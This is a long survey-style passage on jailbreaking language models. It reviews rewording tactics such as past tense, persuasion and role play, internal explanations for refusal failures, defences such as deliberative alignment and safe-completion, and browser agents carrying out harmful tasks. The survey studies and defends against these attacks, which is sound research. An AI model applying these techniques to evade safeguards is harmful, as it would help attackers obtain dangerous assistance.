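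Scale AI's seven tactics can overlap because they describe different aspects of an attack. Hidden intention describes the order of the messages, obfuscation describes their wording, and output format describes the answer the attacker wants. A single attack can easily have all three, so whoever labels it has to decide which was most important, and two people may reasonably disagree.

Even a narrow trick can fall into several categories. Scale AI's breakdown classifies asking for two answers, one from a well-behaved assistant and one from a badly behaved one, as output format, but it classifies giving the model a single badly behaved character as request framing. Jiang and colleagues list the contrast between two assistants as a tactic of its own.

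### Trying the tactics on new requests

Jiang and colleagues then tested a selection of the tactics they had collected by having a language model use them to rewrite harmful requests from HarmBench. Other programs discarded rewrites that had drifted off the subject or become harmless. The remaining rewrites got a harmful answer from GPT-4 on 79.9% of 159 requests, compared with 78.6% for the automated attack PAIR.

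The difference was larger when the researchers looked for several distinct attacks that worked on the same request. They averaged the success rates for finding one, two, three, four and five different attacks within 30 tries. On GPT-4, the average was 60.1% for the users' tactics and 44.9% for PAIR.

Tactics from real conversations also work on requests and models that the original users never tried. But we can learn little from the test about any particular tactic, since each rewrite combined several. One tactic, a closing sentence that leads into the answer, was tested separately. Including it every time raised success against Vicuna, an older open-weight model, from 92.7% to 95.1%. The success rate without it was already so high that there was little room for improvement.

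### Changing the tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2025) made a much smaller change by turning harmful requests into questions about the past. A harmless equivalent would be to change "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" to "How did people get red wine out of carpets?"

The study used 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten kinds of harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, reworded the requests using a short instruction and a few examples. Each request got up to 20 attempts, and the attack counted as a success if at least one attempt drew a harmful answer. No person chose the wording or reacted to the replies, so the study measures the effect of wording, not human skill.

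GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3 70B, and a set of fixed rules each judged the answers. The first three columns of results below use GPT-4's verdicts.

| Model | Direct request | Future tense | Past tense | Past tense, Llama 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 11% | 27% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 5% | 53% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 25% | 74% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 59% | 74% | 51% |
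| o1-preview | 2% | 56% | 78% | 50% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 39% | 82% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 42% | 83% | 66% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 45% | 84% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 61% | 88% | 65% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 94% | 98% | 56% |

Putting requests in the past tense raised the success rate on every model, whichever judge was used. The size of the increase is less certain, because the two judges in the table differ by 23 points on GPT-4o and by 42 on R2D2. The Llama 3 judge was told to count an answer as harmful only if it gave specific details, which may account for part of the difference.

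Some of the increase also comes from having 20 attempts. The fairest measure of the wording alone is the first attempt's success rate, which the researchers report for GPT-4o. It was 57%, compared with 1% for direct requests. A single change of wording therefore caused most of the effect on that model.

Llama 3 8B did best, but the researchers had given it a system prompt that encourages refusals, while most of the other models had only their usual one. R2D2's result is more surprising because its developers had trained it specifically to withstand GCG, the attack that searches for computed strings. That training gave it very little protection against a change of tense.

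OpenAI's models show a similar contrast. The newer GPT-4o was much more resistant than GPT-3.5 Turbo to the older attack, GCG's computed strings, but more vulnerable to past-tense rewording. With Llama 3 as the judge, the GCG strings succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to GPT-4o. Past-tense rewording succeeded on 47% and 65%, respectively.

### How much of the effect is really tense?

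Besides changing the verb, the rewrites in the researchers' examples turn an instruction to produce something, such as a plan or a tutorial, into a question about how people did it. The new request is less specific and asks for information instead of a finished product. Either change might make a refusal less likely.

The future-tense test helps isolate the effect of the past tense, because its rewrites were also questions and had the same number of attempts. They succeeded less often than past-tense rewrites on all ten models, but still far more often than direct requests on nine of them. On GPT-4o, future-tense rewrites succeeded 61% of the time and past-tense rewrites 88%, so only the 27-point difference can be attributed to the past tense in particular. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost the whole effect depended on the past tense, which succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 5% for the future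 tense.

The paper repeats the past-tense instructions where the future-tense ones should be, apparently by mistake. Readers therefore can't check how closely the two sets matched, which weakens this comparison.

On most models, the attack almost always succeeded with requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm, but it did worse with harassment, disinformation and sexual content. It also sometimes failed on very specific requests, such as one for a poem praising a particular event. A question about the past is a much more natural way to ask for general knowledge than for a new piece of writing.

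The same limit affects the results for o1-mini and o1-preview, the newest models in the study, which both reason at length before they answer. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that many of the answers GPT-4 had classified as harmful would be less useful to an attacker. For instance, when asked for an article, the models might explain in general terms how to write one. The high success rates for these two models therefore overstate what an attacker would have gained.

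The tense experiment also suggests another reason why some multi-turn attacks work. In Crescendo, a well-known automated attack, a series of innocent questions leads up to the harmful one. *One-Shot is Enough* (2025) reports that Crescendo succeeded on 98% of a set of harmful tasks with GPT-4. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that the last question in Crescendo's main published example is in the past tense. They argue that using the past tense is often enough on its own, so some attacks that appear to depend on a long conversation may work because of the wording of one message.

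### Training a model to refuse the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to fix this weakness in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They wrote 394 past-tense versions of half of the 100 requests and paired each version with a refusal. They trained the model on these pairs mixed with ordinary conversations in different proportions, then tested it on the other half of the requests. They also measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar subjects.

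| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples stopped the attack almost completely, including on requests the model had not seen in training. But a mixture with 5% refusals made the model decline about one in five harmless requests, up from one in 33. The 2% mixture seems like the better compromise, because it cut successful attacks by two-thirds and only doubled a low rate of over-refusal. The researchers think more data would improve the balance further.

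These results cover only past-tense attacks, so they don't show whether the training would also protect the model against other rewording. They also don't show whether the trained model would refuse honest questions about history, because the over-refusal test used ordinary borderline requests. A model that has learned to refuse harmful questions about the past might be especially likely to refuse harmless ones in the same form.

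### Persuasion

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, tested a kind of rewording closer to what people do when they want something from each other. They took 40 persuasion techniques from decades of social science research and used them to automatically generate persuasive versions of harmful requests. As in the tense study, the success of these prompts shows what the wording can do, but a person writing their own might do better or worse.

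The persuasive prompts succeeded more than 92% of the time on Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with ten trials for each request. They did better than the comparison attacks based on computed strings or similar searches. The researchers also found that more advanced models were more susceptible, and suggested that this might be because they understand persuasion better.

The 92% figure covers the whole collection of techniques over ten tries, so it doesn't measure the effect of any one appeal. It also isolates persuasion less cleanly than the tense study isolates tense, because a persuasive version of a request is longer than the original and usually adds a situation, a reason and a tone of voice. Jiang and colleagues analyzed 398 of these prompts with GPT-4 and found an average of about four tactics in each. Some of the success could come from features that have little to do with persuasion,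 such as a fictional setting or extra detail that distracts from the request.

Zeng and colleagues found that the defences they designed against their persuasive prompts also worked against other types of attack. This suggests that persuasive prompts have something in common with other jailbreaks, though it doesn't show what.

### Which effects have lasted?

The tense and persuasion studies tested only models that are now old. The past-tense attack has been public since 2024, and fixing it takes only a few hundred training examples, so its 2024 success rates are a poor guide to how well it works on models from late 2026.

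In Franco's 2026 tests of three Claude models, a single persuasive rewrite worked less than 8% of the time on each model. The 92% success rate from 2024 is for ten tries. If every try had the same independent chance of success, ten tries would succeed about 26% of the time on Opus 4.8, 4% on Fable 5 and 55% on Fable 5.1. Real tries are not independent, so the true rates would probably be lower.

Persuasion thus appears to work much less often than it did in 2024, though it still sometimes succeeds. The two studies used different requests, judges and attacking models, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Part of the drop could also reflect differences between companies, since the 2024 figures come from Meta's and OpenAI's models and the 2026 figures from Anthropic's.

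Simple disguises, such as encoding, have worked less well, and they almost never succeeded in Franco's tests. Scale AI's red team counted these fixed changes as obfuscation, but also included inventing new terms during a conversation and adjusting them when the model refused.

Sensitivity to wording in general lasted at least into 2025. In OpenAI's pyrotechnics example, o3 responded differently to two wordings of a request, neither of which used a disguise or a persuasive story.

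### What can we say about framing?

Request framing is probably the kind of rewording most people think of first, because it includes fiction, role play and claims of good purpose. Role play and fictional characters were among the most common themes in the chat logs. Several of Scale AI's red teamers also said they would normally rely on fiction.

Framing was less prominent in the red teamers' successes against the hardened models. On RR, it was the main tactic in only 13 of 124 successful attacks. One red teamer described the RR defence as nearly immune to fiction, and others found CYGNET resistant to it. Some had a lot of success with fictional settings on LAT and DERTA, while others thought these models resisted them better than most.

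We can't conclude from this that framing had stopped working. It also appears in the published conversations in attacks with other labels, and a story that fails alone may still help another tactic succeed. It is equally possible that some of those stories made no difference and the red teamers included them out of habit.

A fair test would send the same requests to the same model with and without the fictional setting, using the same judge and number of tries. Ideally, the plain version would also include a harmless introduction as long as the fictional setting, to rule out the effect of extra text. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) uses part of this design on a larger scale. Its test set has 300 harmful requests, each in its original form and in 35 jailbreak styles, for 10,800 prompts.

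With a set like this, a difference between two styles can't be due to one having easier requests. But some styles still change several things at once. One gives the model a character to play and also tells it to ignore its safety rules, so if that style succeeds, a tester would have to test the two separately to learn whether the role play had any effect.

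## Why does refusal training miss reworded requests?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion stopped past-tense attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo almost completely by training it on a few hundred extra examples. This shows that the model could learn to refuse those requests, but not why its original training hadn't taught it to.

Researchers have proposed several explanations, some about the training and others about what happens inside the model as it starts to answer. Another is that the words of a request often don't reveal who is asking or why. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions about which rewordings should work and which fixes should help.

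### Competing aims and gaps in training

Much of the later work starts from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who proposed two ways in which safety training fails.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" calls one cause competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can write a request that makes them conflict. For example, a user might ask a library chatbot for the ending of a detective novel, which it must not reveal, and tell it to reply only in cheerful rhyming couplets. The style instruction is harmless, but a standard refusal would break it, so the model's training to follow instructions favours an answer.

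The other reason is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from an enormous range of text, but its safety training covers a much smaller range. It can therefore follow requests in forms that it has never learned to refuse. For example, GPT-4 could follow instructions written in a common encoding, but its safety training probably included few or no such requests.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by using them to design new attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the requests tested, including all 32 taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming. One attack told GPT-4 to open its answer in a way that made a refusal unlikely to follow. When the researchers replaced only this opening with a neutral greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. The attack therefore depended on the conflict between instructions, and extra text around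 the request was not enough.

This is good evidence that the two ideas help people find attacks, but weaker evidence about why those attacks work, because the researchers could not see the companies' training data and had to guess what it lacked. Competing objectives is also a loose explanation, because we can attribute any harmful answer after the fact to helpfulness outweighing safety.

Wei and colleagues predicted that making models larger would not solve either problem, because the conflict between aims comes from what the training rewards, and a larger model can read even more kinds of input that its safety training never covered. The second half of this prediction has only partly held up. Encoding and other fixed disguises almost never worked in Franco's 2026 tests of Claude models, even though those models can read far more than GPT-4 could in 2023. Developers can evidently close a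 particular gap once they know about it.

A model trained to resist one kind of jailbreak may still be vulnerable to others. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) describes safety training on some categories of unfinished prompt. The model became more vulnerable to most of the categories left out, which suggests that it had learned surface patterns. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that techniques a model resists separately can succeed when combined.

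Refusal training does carry over to some inputs it never covered. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite studies in which safety training in English also worked in other languages. They suggest, without testing it, that a model represents a sentence and its translation in much the same way but represents past and present tense differently. Unless we know which differences affect whether a model refuses, we can use mismatched generalisation to explain a jailbreak after someone finds it, but not to decide where to look for the next one.

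### The first few words of an answer

Refusals tend to begin in the same few ways. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

The researchers then tested the base model, which had received no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers began its answers with a short refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the base version of Google's Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, so a model can look safe even if training changes only the first few words of its answers.

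To find out whether training had in fact done this, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models at each point in a harmful answer. For a request x and an answer y, they measured

D_KL( π_chat(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) )

This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the two models give the same probabilities for token k and grows as those probabilities differ more. It was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so safety training had changed how the models began their answers much more than how they continued. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

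Qi and colleagues think ordinary training methods produce this pattern. People who write example answers don't start giving harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through. In preference training, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces the harmful continuations that the scoring would penalise.

Someone using an ordinary chat window can't write the opening of the model's answer, but rewording the request can make the answer less likely to open with a refusal. If the refusal is shallow, the attacker needs only one answer that doesn't open with a refusal. Suppose the model still refuses a reworded request 90% of the time. If tries were independent, 20 of them would produce at least one answer about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰).

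Rewording requests to GPT-4o in the past tense succeeded for 57% of requests on the first attempt and 88% within 20 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, nearly 100% of requests would have succeeded within 20, so the model must have refused some requests much more consistently than others.

One remedy is to train models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Qi and colleagues found that this often made models more resistant to some common attacks. But skilled people could still get past this kind of training. In 2024, Scale AI's red team broke DERTA, which also trains a model to refuse partway through an answer, more often than any other defence it tested.

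*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current models' safety training as shallow. Its method keeps the decision near the start of the response but replaces the usual refusal phrase with a written assessment of the request, followed by an explicit decision. The trained model then differs from the untrained one throughout the assessment, not just in its first few words.

### A signal for refusal

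Other researchers have looked for refusal in a model's internal activity. As a model processes a prompt, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in this space is a pattern of change in the numbers, and it often corresponds to something recognisable, such as the language of the text.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found that a direction in each model's internal activations largely controlled refusal. The models answered harmful requests they would normally have refused when the researchers suppressed activity along this direction, and refused harmless ones when they increased it. For example, a Gemma model asked for the health benefits of yoga declined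 because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

If refusal depends heavily on one signal, a rewording only has to weaken that signal, even if the request still looks harmful in other respects. Arditi and colleagues found that computed strings, such as those produced by GCG, weaken the signal, but they did not test rewording by people.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) later found a more complicated structure, with several directions that affect refusal independently and regions in which every direction affects it.

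In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline for different reasons. Some prompts were harmful, while others were incomplete or asked for things the model couldn't do. The direction for each set was usually quite different from the others, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful prompts and more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

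So the 2024 finding oversimplified the model's internal activity, but it still describes fairly well what happens when someone makes the model more likely to refuse. Joad and colleagues tested only three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and much larger commercial models may behave differently.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that models have one direction in their internal activity for how harmful an instruction is and another for refusing it. Strengthening the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing that judgement. A model might therefore answer a reworded request even though it still internally represents the request as harmful.

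### What role play changes inside a model

This seems to happen with role play. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) took harmful requests from two public test sets and wrote a harmless counterpart to each, with the same topic and form. They put both versions inside four role-play settings and gave them to four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the harmful requests without role play, depending on the model and test set, and 0% to 10.4% with it.

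The researchers measured how differently each model represented the harmful and harmless versions, first at the request and then just before the answer. A score of 1 means the difference was as strong as without role play, and 0 means it had disappeared along the direction measured.

| Outcome with role play | At the request | Just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model stopped refusing | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
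| Model still refused | not given here | 0.26–0.30 |

These scores come from three of the models on one test set. When role play got past a refusal, most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests was still there as the model read the request, but little remained by the time it began to answer.

For every model except Gemma, the plain requests came with a standard system prompt and the role-play requests did not, so role play may not account for all of the drop in refusals. Gemma received no system prompt in either case, and its internal activity showed the same pattern.

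Editing the models' internal activity just before the answer brought refusals back, so the fading signal probably helps cause the failure. But the edits also made the models refuse more harmless requests. One edit, which reversed the effect of the fictional scenario, raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

Chowdhury and colleagues also measured the effect of each part of a role-play prompt, which helps answer whether framing works by itself. Adding a scenario to a prompt that already had task instructions raised harmful answers by 38.4 points on average, while adding task instructions to one that already had a scenario raised them by 53.7. Giving the model a character to play, on top of both, added only 12.4. The scenario and the instructions each had a larger effect when the other was present. Much of what people call role play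 may therefore be ordinary task instructions, as the idea of competing objectives would predict.

Other kinds of rewording have different effects. *HARC* (2026) compared three known attacks. A role-play prompt weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Rewrites by PAIR, the automated attack that repeatedly revises a request, pushed the harmfulness signal below zero, but the refusal signal was active. Disguising the request as computer code suppressed both signals.

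With role play and PAIR, both signals returned strongly while the model was writing its answer, but too late to change the outcome. This fits Qi's finding that the answer's opening words matter most. PAIR's results are harder to reconcile with the idea that a refusal signal is enough to make a model refuse, because these attacks succeeded while the signal was active.

### When a new framing is real evidence

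Answering a reworded request is sometimes the best decision available to the model, although we have treated it as a mistake so far. A nurse, a novelist and a poisoner might all ask, in the same words, which common medicines are dangerous together. If the person adds that they are checking charts on a hospital ward, a legitimate purpose becomes more likely.

Suppose 1,000 people use each of two wordings of this question. The first openly states a wish to hurt someone, and 900 of its users mean harm. The second mentions the hospital ward, and only 10 of its users mean harm. Suppose also that answering someone who means harm does 20 times as much damage as refusing someone who doesn't.

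| | Openly hostile wording | Hospital wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful askers | 900 | 10 |
| Legitimate askers | 100 | 990 |
| Cost of answering everyone | 18,000 | 200 |
| Cost of refusing everyone | 100 | 990 |

The model should refuse the first wording and answer the second, even though answering the second helps 10 people who mean harm. In general, if answering someone who means harm does h times as much damage as refusing a legitimate user, refusing does less damage when more than 1/(1 + h) of the people asking mean harm. For h = 20, that threshold is about 4.8%.

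Now suppose attackers learn that the hospital wording works, and 90 of them switch to it. The wording then has 100 harmful users among 1,090, or about 9.2%. Answering everyone produces a total loss of 2,000, while refusing everyone still produces a loss of 990, so the model should now refuse. All 990 legitimate users then go without an answer, even though the wording and the nurses using it are the same as before.

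The threshold also depends on how bad the worst outcome is. If h were 1,000, as it might be for a question about biological weapons, the model should refuse whenever more than about 0.1% of askers mean harm. It would then refuse the hospital wording even before any attackers switched to it. A developer worried about rare disasters will therefore accept a lot of over-refusal on nearby subjects.

Tests of over-refusal detect both this kind of caution and simple misreading. According to *STAR-S* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model, wrongly refused 15.3% of the prompts in one test set and 10.4% in another. The testers know that these prompts are harmless and count every refusal as an error, but the model has only the wording to go on. Better reading would fix the refusal to "kill" a Linux process, but it would not help with a question that nurses and poisoners ask in the same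 words.

If refusal training misses reworded requests because they are ambiguous, rewording should work best on subjects that many people have legitimate reasons to ask about. Better training on the request alone should also eventually stop helping, because the request doesn't contain the information the model needs. Ambiguity can't explain why encoded text ever worked, since people with legitimate questions rarely encode them.

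### Training on reworded requests

The most direct way to fill a gap in refusal training is to train on the kind of request it missed. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a method that pairs a direct request with a reworded version and trains the model to refuse both in the same way. The model was trained on 100 HarmBench requests that PAIR had reworded, then tested on 100 different requests in the same format. Success on such a test shows that the training carries over to new subjects, but not whether it carries over to new kinds of rewording.

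This approach also assumes that the new context should make no difference, which is right when the request is harmful whoever makes it. But the context may be the only evidence that an ambiguous request has a good purpose, and a model that learns to ignore it will refuse the nurse too.

In the past-tense experiment, too, the training that stopped the attack made the model refuse many more harmless requests. For comparison, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that Llama 3 8B, with its cautious system prompt, refused 19% of the same harmless requests and still answered 27% of the past-tense attacks. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better on both measures after training on the mixture with 2% refusals, so there is some room to improve one without making the other worse.

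Training data can also target over-refusal. *FalseReject* (2025) pairs harmless requests that look harmful with structured reasoning about them. Reasoning models trained only on general problems rarely refused harmless requests, but they did badly on harmful ones. Adding the FalseReject examples to their training made them much safer, and they still answered nearly all the harmless requests.

### Reasoning about the rules before answering

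OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes many failures to two features of older training. Models had to answer without time to think, even in difficult cases, and had to infer the rules from thousands of labelled examples. Deliberative alignment instead teaches the model the text of the safety policy and trains it to reason about that text before answering.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It gives this model a request along with the relevant policy, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model on the request, reasoning and answer, so that it learns to recall the policy. In a final round of reinforcement learning, OpenAI gives the policy to a reward model, which scores the answers.

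In OpenAI's main example, o1 receives an encoded request for help in hiding payments from the police. It decodes the request, flags an apparent attempt to trick it, compares the request with the policy and refuses. This addresses mismatched generalisation because the same ability that lets the model decode a disguised request also lets it apply the policy to that request.

OpenAI (2024) gives these figures in the *OpenAI o1 System Card*:

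| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests, safe answers | 71.3% | 92% |
| Toxic conversations from real users, safe answers | 94.5% | 98% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful, answered | 92.4% | 94% |
| Harmful requests with images, safe answers | 99% | 96% |
| Harmless requests with images, answered | 48% | 96% |

On the text tests, o1 was safer and also refused fewer harmless requests, a combination that had been hard to achieve with ordinary refusal training. On the image tests, it was slightly less safe but answered twice as many harmless requests. But the two models differ in much more than their safety training, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to deliberative alignment.

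High scores on these tests also didn't rule out simple failures. The earlier o1-preview scored 93.4% on the difficult harmful requests, slightly better than o1. Yet it answered at least half of the requests when they were reworded in the past tense, though many of those answers would have been of limited use.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained smaller open models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) on this kind of safety reasoning written by stronger models. The smaller models learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers, which internally resembled the behaviour of the same models before this training. Many requests that got an unsafe answer on a single try got safe answers more than half the time when the researchers sampled eight answers to each.

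Choosing the answer that least resembled the original model's output cut attack success by 28% to 35% on three test sets. Scores also fell by about 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on a general knowledge test, though Pathmanathan and Huang describe the loss as minimal.

*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) similarly argues for reasoning, on the grounds that a model often has relevant knowledge that ordinary refusal training doesn't teach it to use against unfamiliar attacks. The paper's method got models to use more of that knowledge, but it still did worse than the best existing methods on some attacks.

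Reasoning can also reduce over-refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trained a small model to explore a harmful line of thought and then return to a safe answer. The model had the lowest over-refusal rate among a wide range of models, without becoming less safe.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, accounts for ambiguous requests more than the other methods do. Even if a model can't tell who is asking, it can judge what its answer would let someone do. In the pyrotechnics example, GPT-5 declined to give firing currents or circuit values, but pointed to safety standards and offered a checklist of questions for a supplier. That answer is somewhat useful to a professional but little help to an attacker, however the request is worded.

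Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training in a controlled experiment on two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared the two approaches using o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many respects. The test used about 9,000 prompts from ordinary ChatGPT use.

In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety on openly malicious requests about the same. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests for help with illegal acts, although the researchers think those failures were mostly less serious. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 points on malicious ones.

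The remaining failures were also milder. On questions related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The attack success rate alone would not show this improvement, because it counts every unsafe answer equally.

In the controlled experiment, human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. The clearest gain was in helpfulness. Reviewers found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied.

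These tests provide little evidence about determined attackers, since the prompts came from ordinary use. The request also still matters under the new policy. If a user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even general information that it would otherwise give. Removing that statement will therefore get the user more information, though ideally nothing that would help much in causing harm.

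More recent results suggest that progress on jailbreaks has been uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports a test in which attackers adapt and escalate over a conversation with the bare model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, did about as well as GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI treats these results as a rough guide because it is still changing the test, but they provide no evidence that the newer model was harder to jailbreak.

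### How well the explanations fit

Mismatched generalisation fits the tense results best. The rewritten requests contained no conflicting instructions, and a few hundred examples fixed the problem. Ambiguity probably contributed, since most people who ask how something was done in the past are just curious. That would also explain why questions about the future worked less well.

Role play, by contrast, is better explained by competing objectives than by a failure to recognise harmful requests in an unfamiliar setting. If the models had failed to recognise them, the internal difference between harmful and harmless versions should have faded at the request, and it mostly didn't. The internal measurements suggest that the competition is decided shortly before the answer begins. When a person gives a believable reason for asking, ambiguity may matter just as much.

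Ambiguity is the most natural explanation for why attacks over several messages work. Each question in a series can seem innocent enough to answer, and a model that judges each message separately may never consider them together. This is mostly inference. The experiments on opening words and on role play used single prompts, so they can't show how a refusal signal changes during a conversation. They also don't explain why DERTA sometimes complied when a red teamer repeated a direct request, which adds no new context and hides nothing.

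The explanations also don't account for how much models differ. The past tense worked far better than the future tense on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the two worked almost equally well on R2D2. In Franco's tests, a single persuasive rewrite succeeded much more often on Fable 5.1 than on the older Fable 5. Even if the newer attacking model accounts for some of that increase, Anthropic could not have predicted it from these theories.

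## Do refusals hold when the model acts and does not just answer?

Most of the jailbreaks described so far produced text, but many language models now also act for their users. A browser agent is a language model with software that lets it operate a web browser. The user gives it a goal, such as booking a table for four. At each step, the software gives the model the contents of the current page and its earlier actions, and the model chooses the next action, such as clicking a button or typing into a box.

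A model that refuses a request in chat might still carry it out as an agent. Refusal training mostly pairs short requests with written answers, while an agent reads long web pages and produces commands. This could be another case of mismatched generalisation, in which a model can work in settings that its safety training did not cover. Harm can also build up from steps that look innocent one at a time, as when an agent enters repeated guesses at a stranger's password. And a written refusal doesn't prevent harm if the model then takes the harmful action anyway.

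### A hundred harmful tasks

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, tested this on eight then-current models. They built BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for browser agents. They adapted 54 from two public test sets, HarmBench and AirBench 2024, and wrote the other 46 themselves. In 47 tasks, the agent has to write something harmful and then send or post it. In the other 53, the agent has to do something harmful on a website, such as repeatedly clicking an advertisement to defraud the advertiser.

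Each task also has a chat version with the same aim. For example, the chat task might be to write a plan, and the browser task to email the plan to someone. The researchers added any missing details, such as an address, so the agent could finish without asking questions.

To avoid harming anyone, the researchers built 40 imitation websites for 77 of the tasks, including an email service, social networks and government forms. The other 23 tasks needed the real internet, so the researchers watched the agents and were ready to step in. They also checked that each agent could complete ten harmless tasks, to rule out that an agent did nothing harmful only because it couldn't use a browser.

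GPT-4o reviewed what the agent had typed or done and judged whether the agent had tried to carry out the harmful task.

### Direct requests and human rewrites

The table shows how many of the 100 tasks each model attempted. The third column of numbers includes the tasks the agent had already attempted when asked directly.

| Model | Chat, direct request | Agent, direct request | Agent, with human rewrites | Share of agent's refusals overcome by rewrites |
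|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 2 | 11 | 40 | 33% |
| o1-preview | 4 | 13 | 63 | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 25 | 65 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 22 | 70 | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 10 | 73 | 70% |
| o1-mini | 5 | 24 | 84 | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 74 | 98 | 92% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8 | 67 | 99 | 97% |

Every model attempted more harmful tasks as an agent than in chat, before anyone reworded the requests. The difference was by far the largest for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4o attempted 98 tasks in total, 74 of them without any rewording.

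Rewriting mattered more for most of the other models. The Llama agent was the most resistant to direct requests, attempting only 10 tasks, but it attempted 63 of the remaining 90 after the requests were rewritten. Four agents had lower totals than Llama's 73, although all four had attempted more tasks than Llama when asked directly. A developer who tested only direct requests would have wrongly ranked Llama as more resistant than those four.

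Some of the paper's authors wrote three versions of each task, using the seven tactics from Scale AI's earlier study, and tried them on the tasks that an agent had refused. They changed only the user's instructions, and each agent could take at most ten steps.

Kumar and colleagues also tried three fixed texts, adding each one unchanged to every task. One was a passage telling the agent that it was in a test environment where nothing it did could hurt anyone. The other two were computed strings. Human rewrites had the highest success rate on all eight agents, but people had three tailored attempts at each task, while each fixed text had one. The test-environment passage brought the total to 94 on GPT-4o, nearly as many as the human rewrites, but added nothing to the total on Claude 3 Opus.

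### What the rewrites leave unknown

The researchers do not report how long the rewriting took, so we can't calculate the time to jailbreak from these results. Three rewrites could take someone with practice a few minutes, but that is a guess.

We also can't tell how well an outsider would have done. Scale AI's red team is among the paper's authors, so some of the rewriters may have been professionals. But they couldn't respond to each refusal, as an attacker can in a live conversation. Someone with half an hour per task might have done better than these totals suggest.

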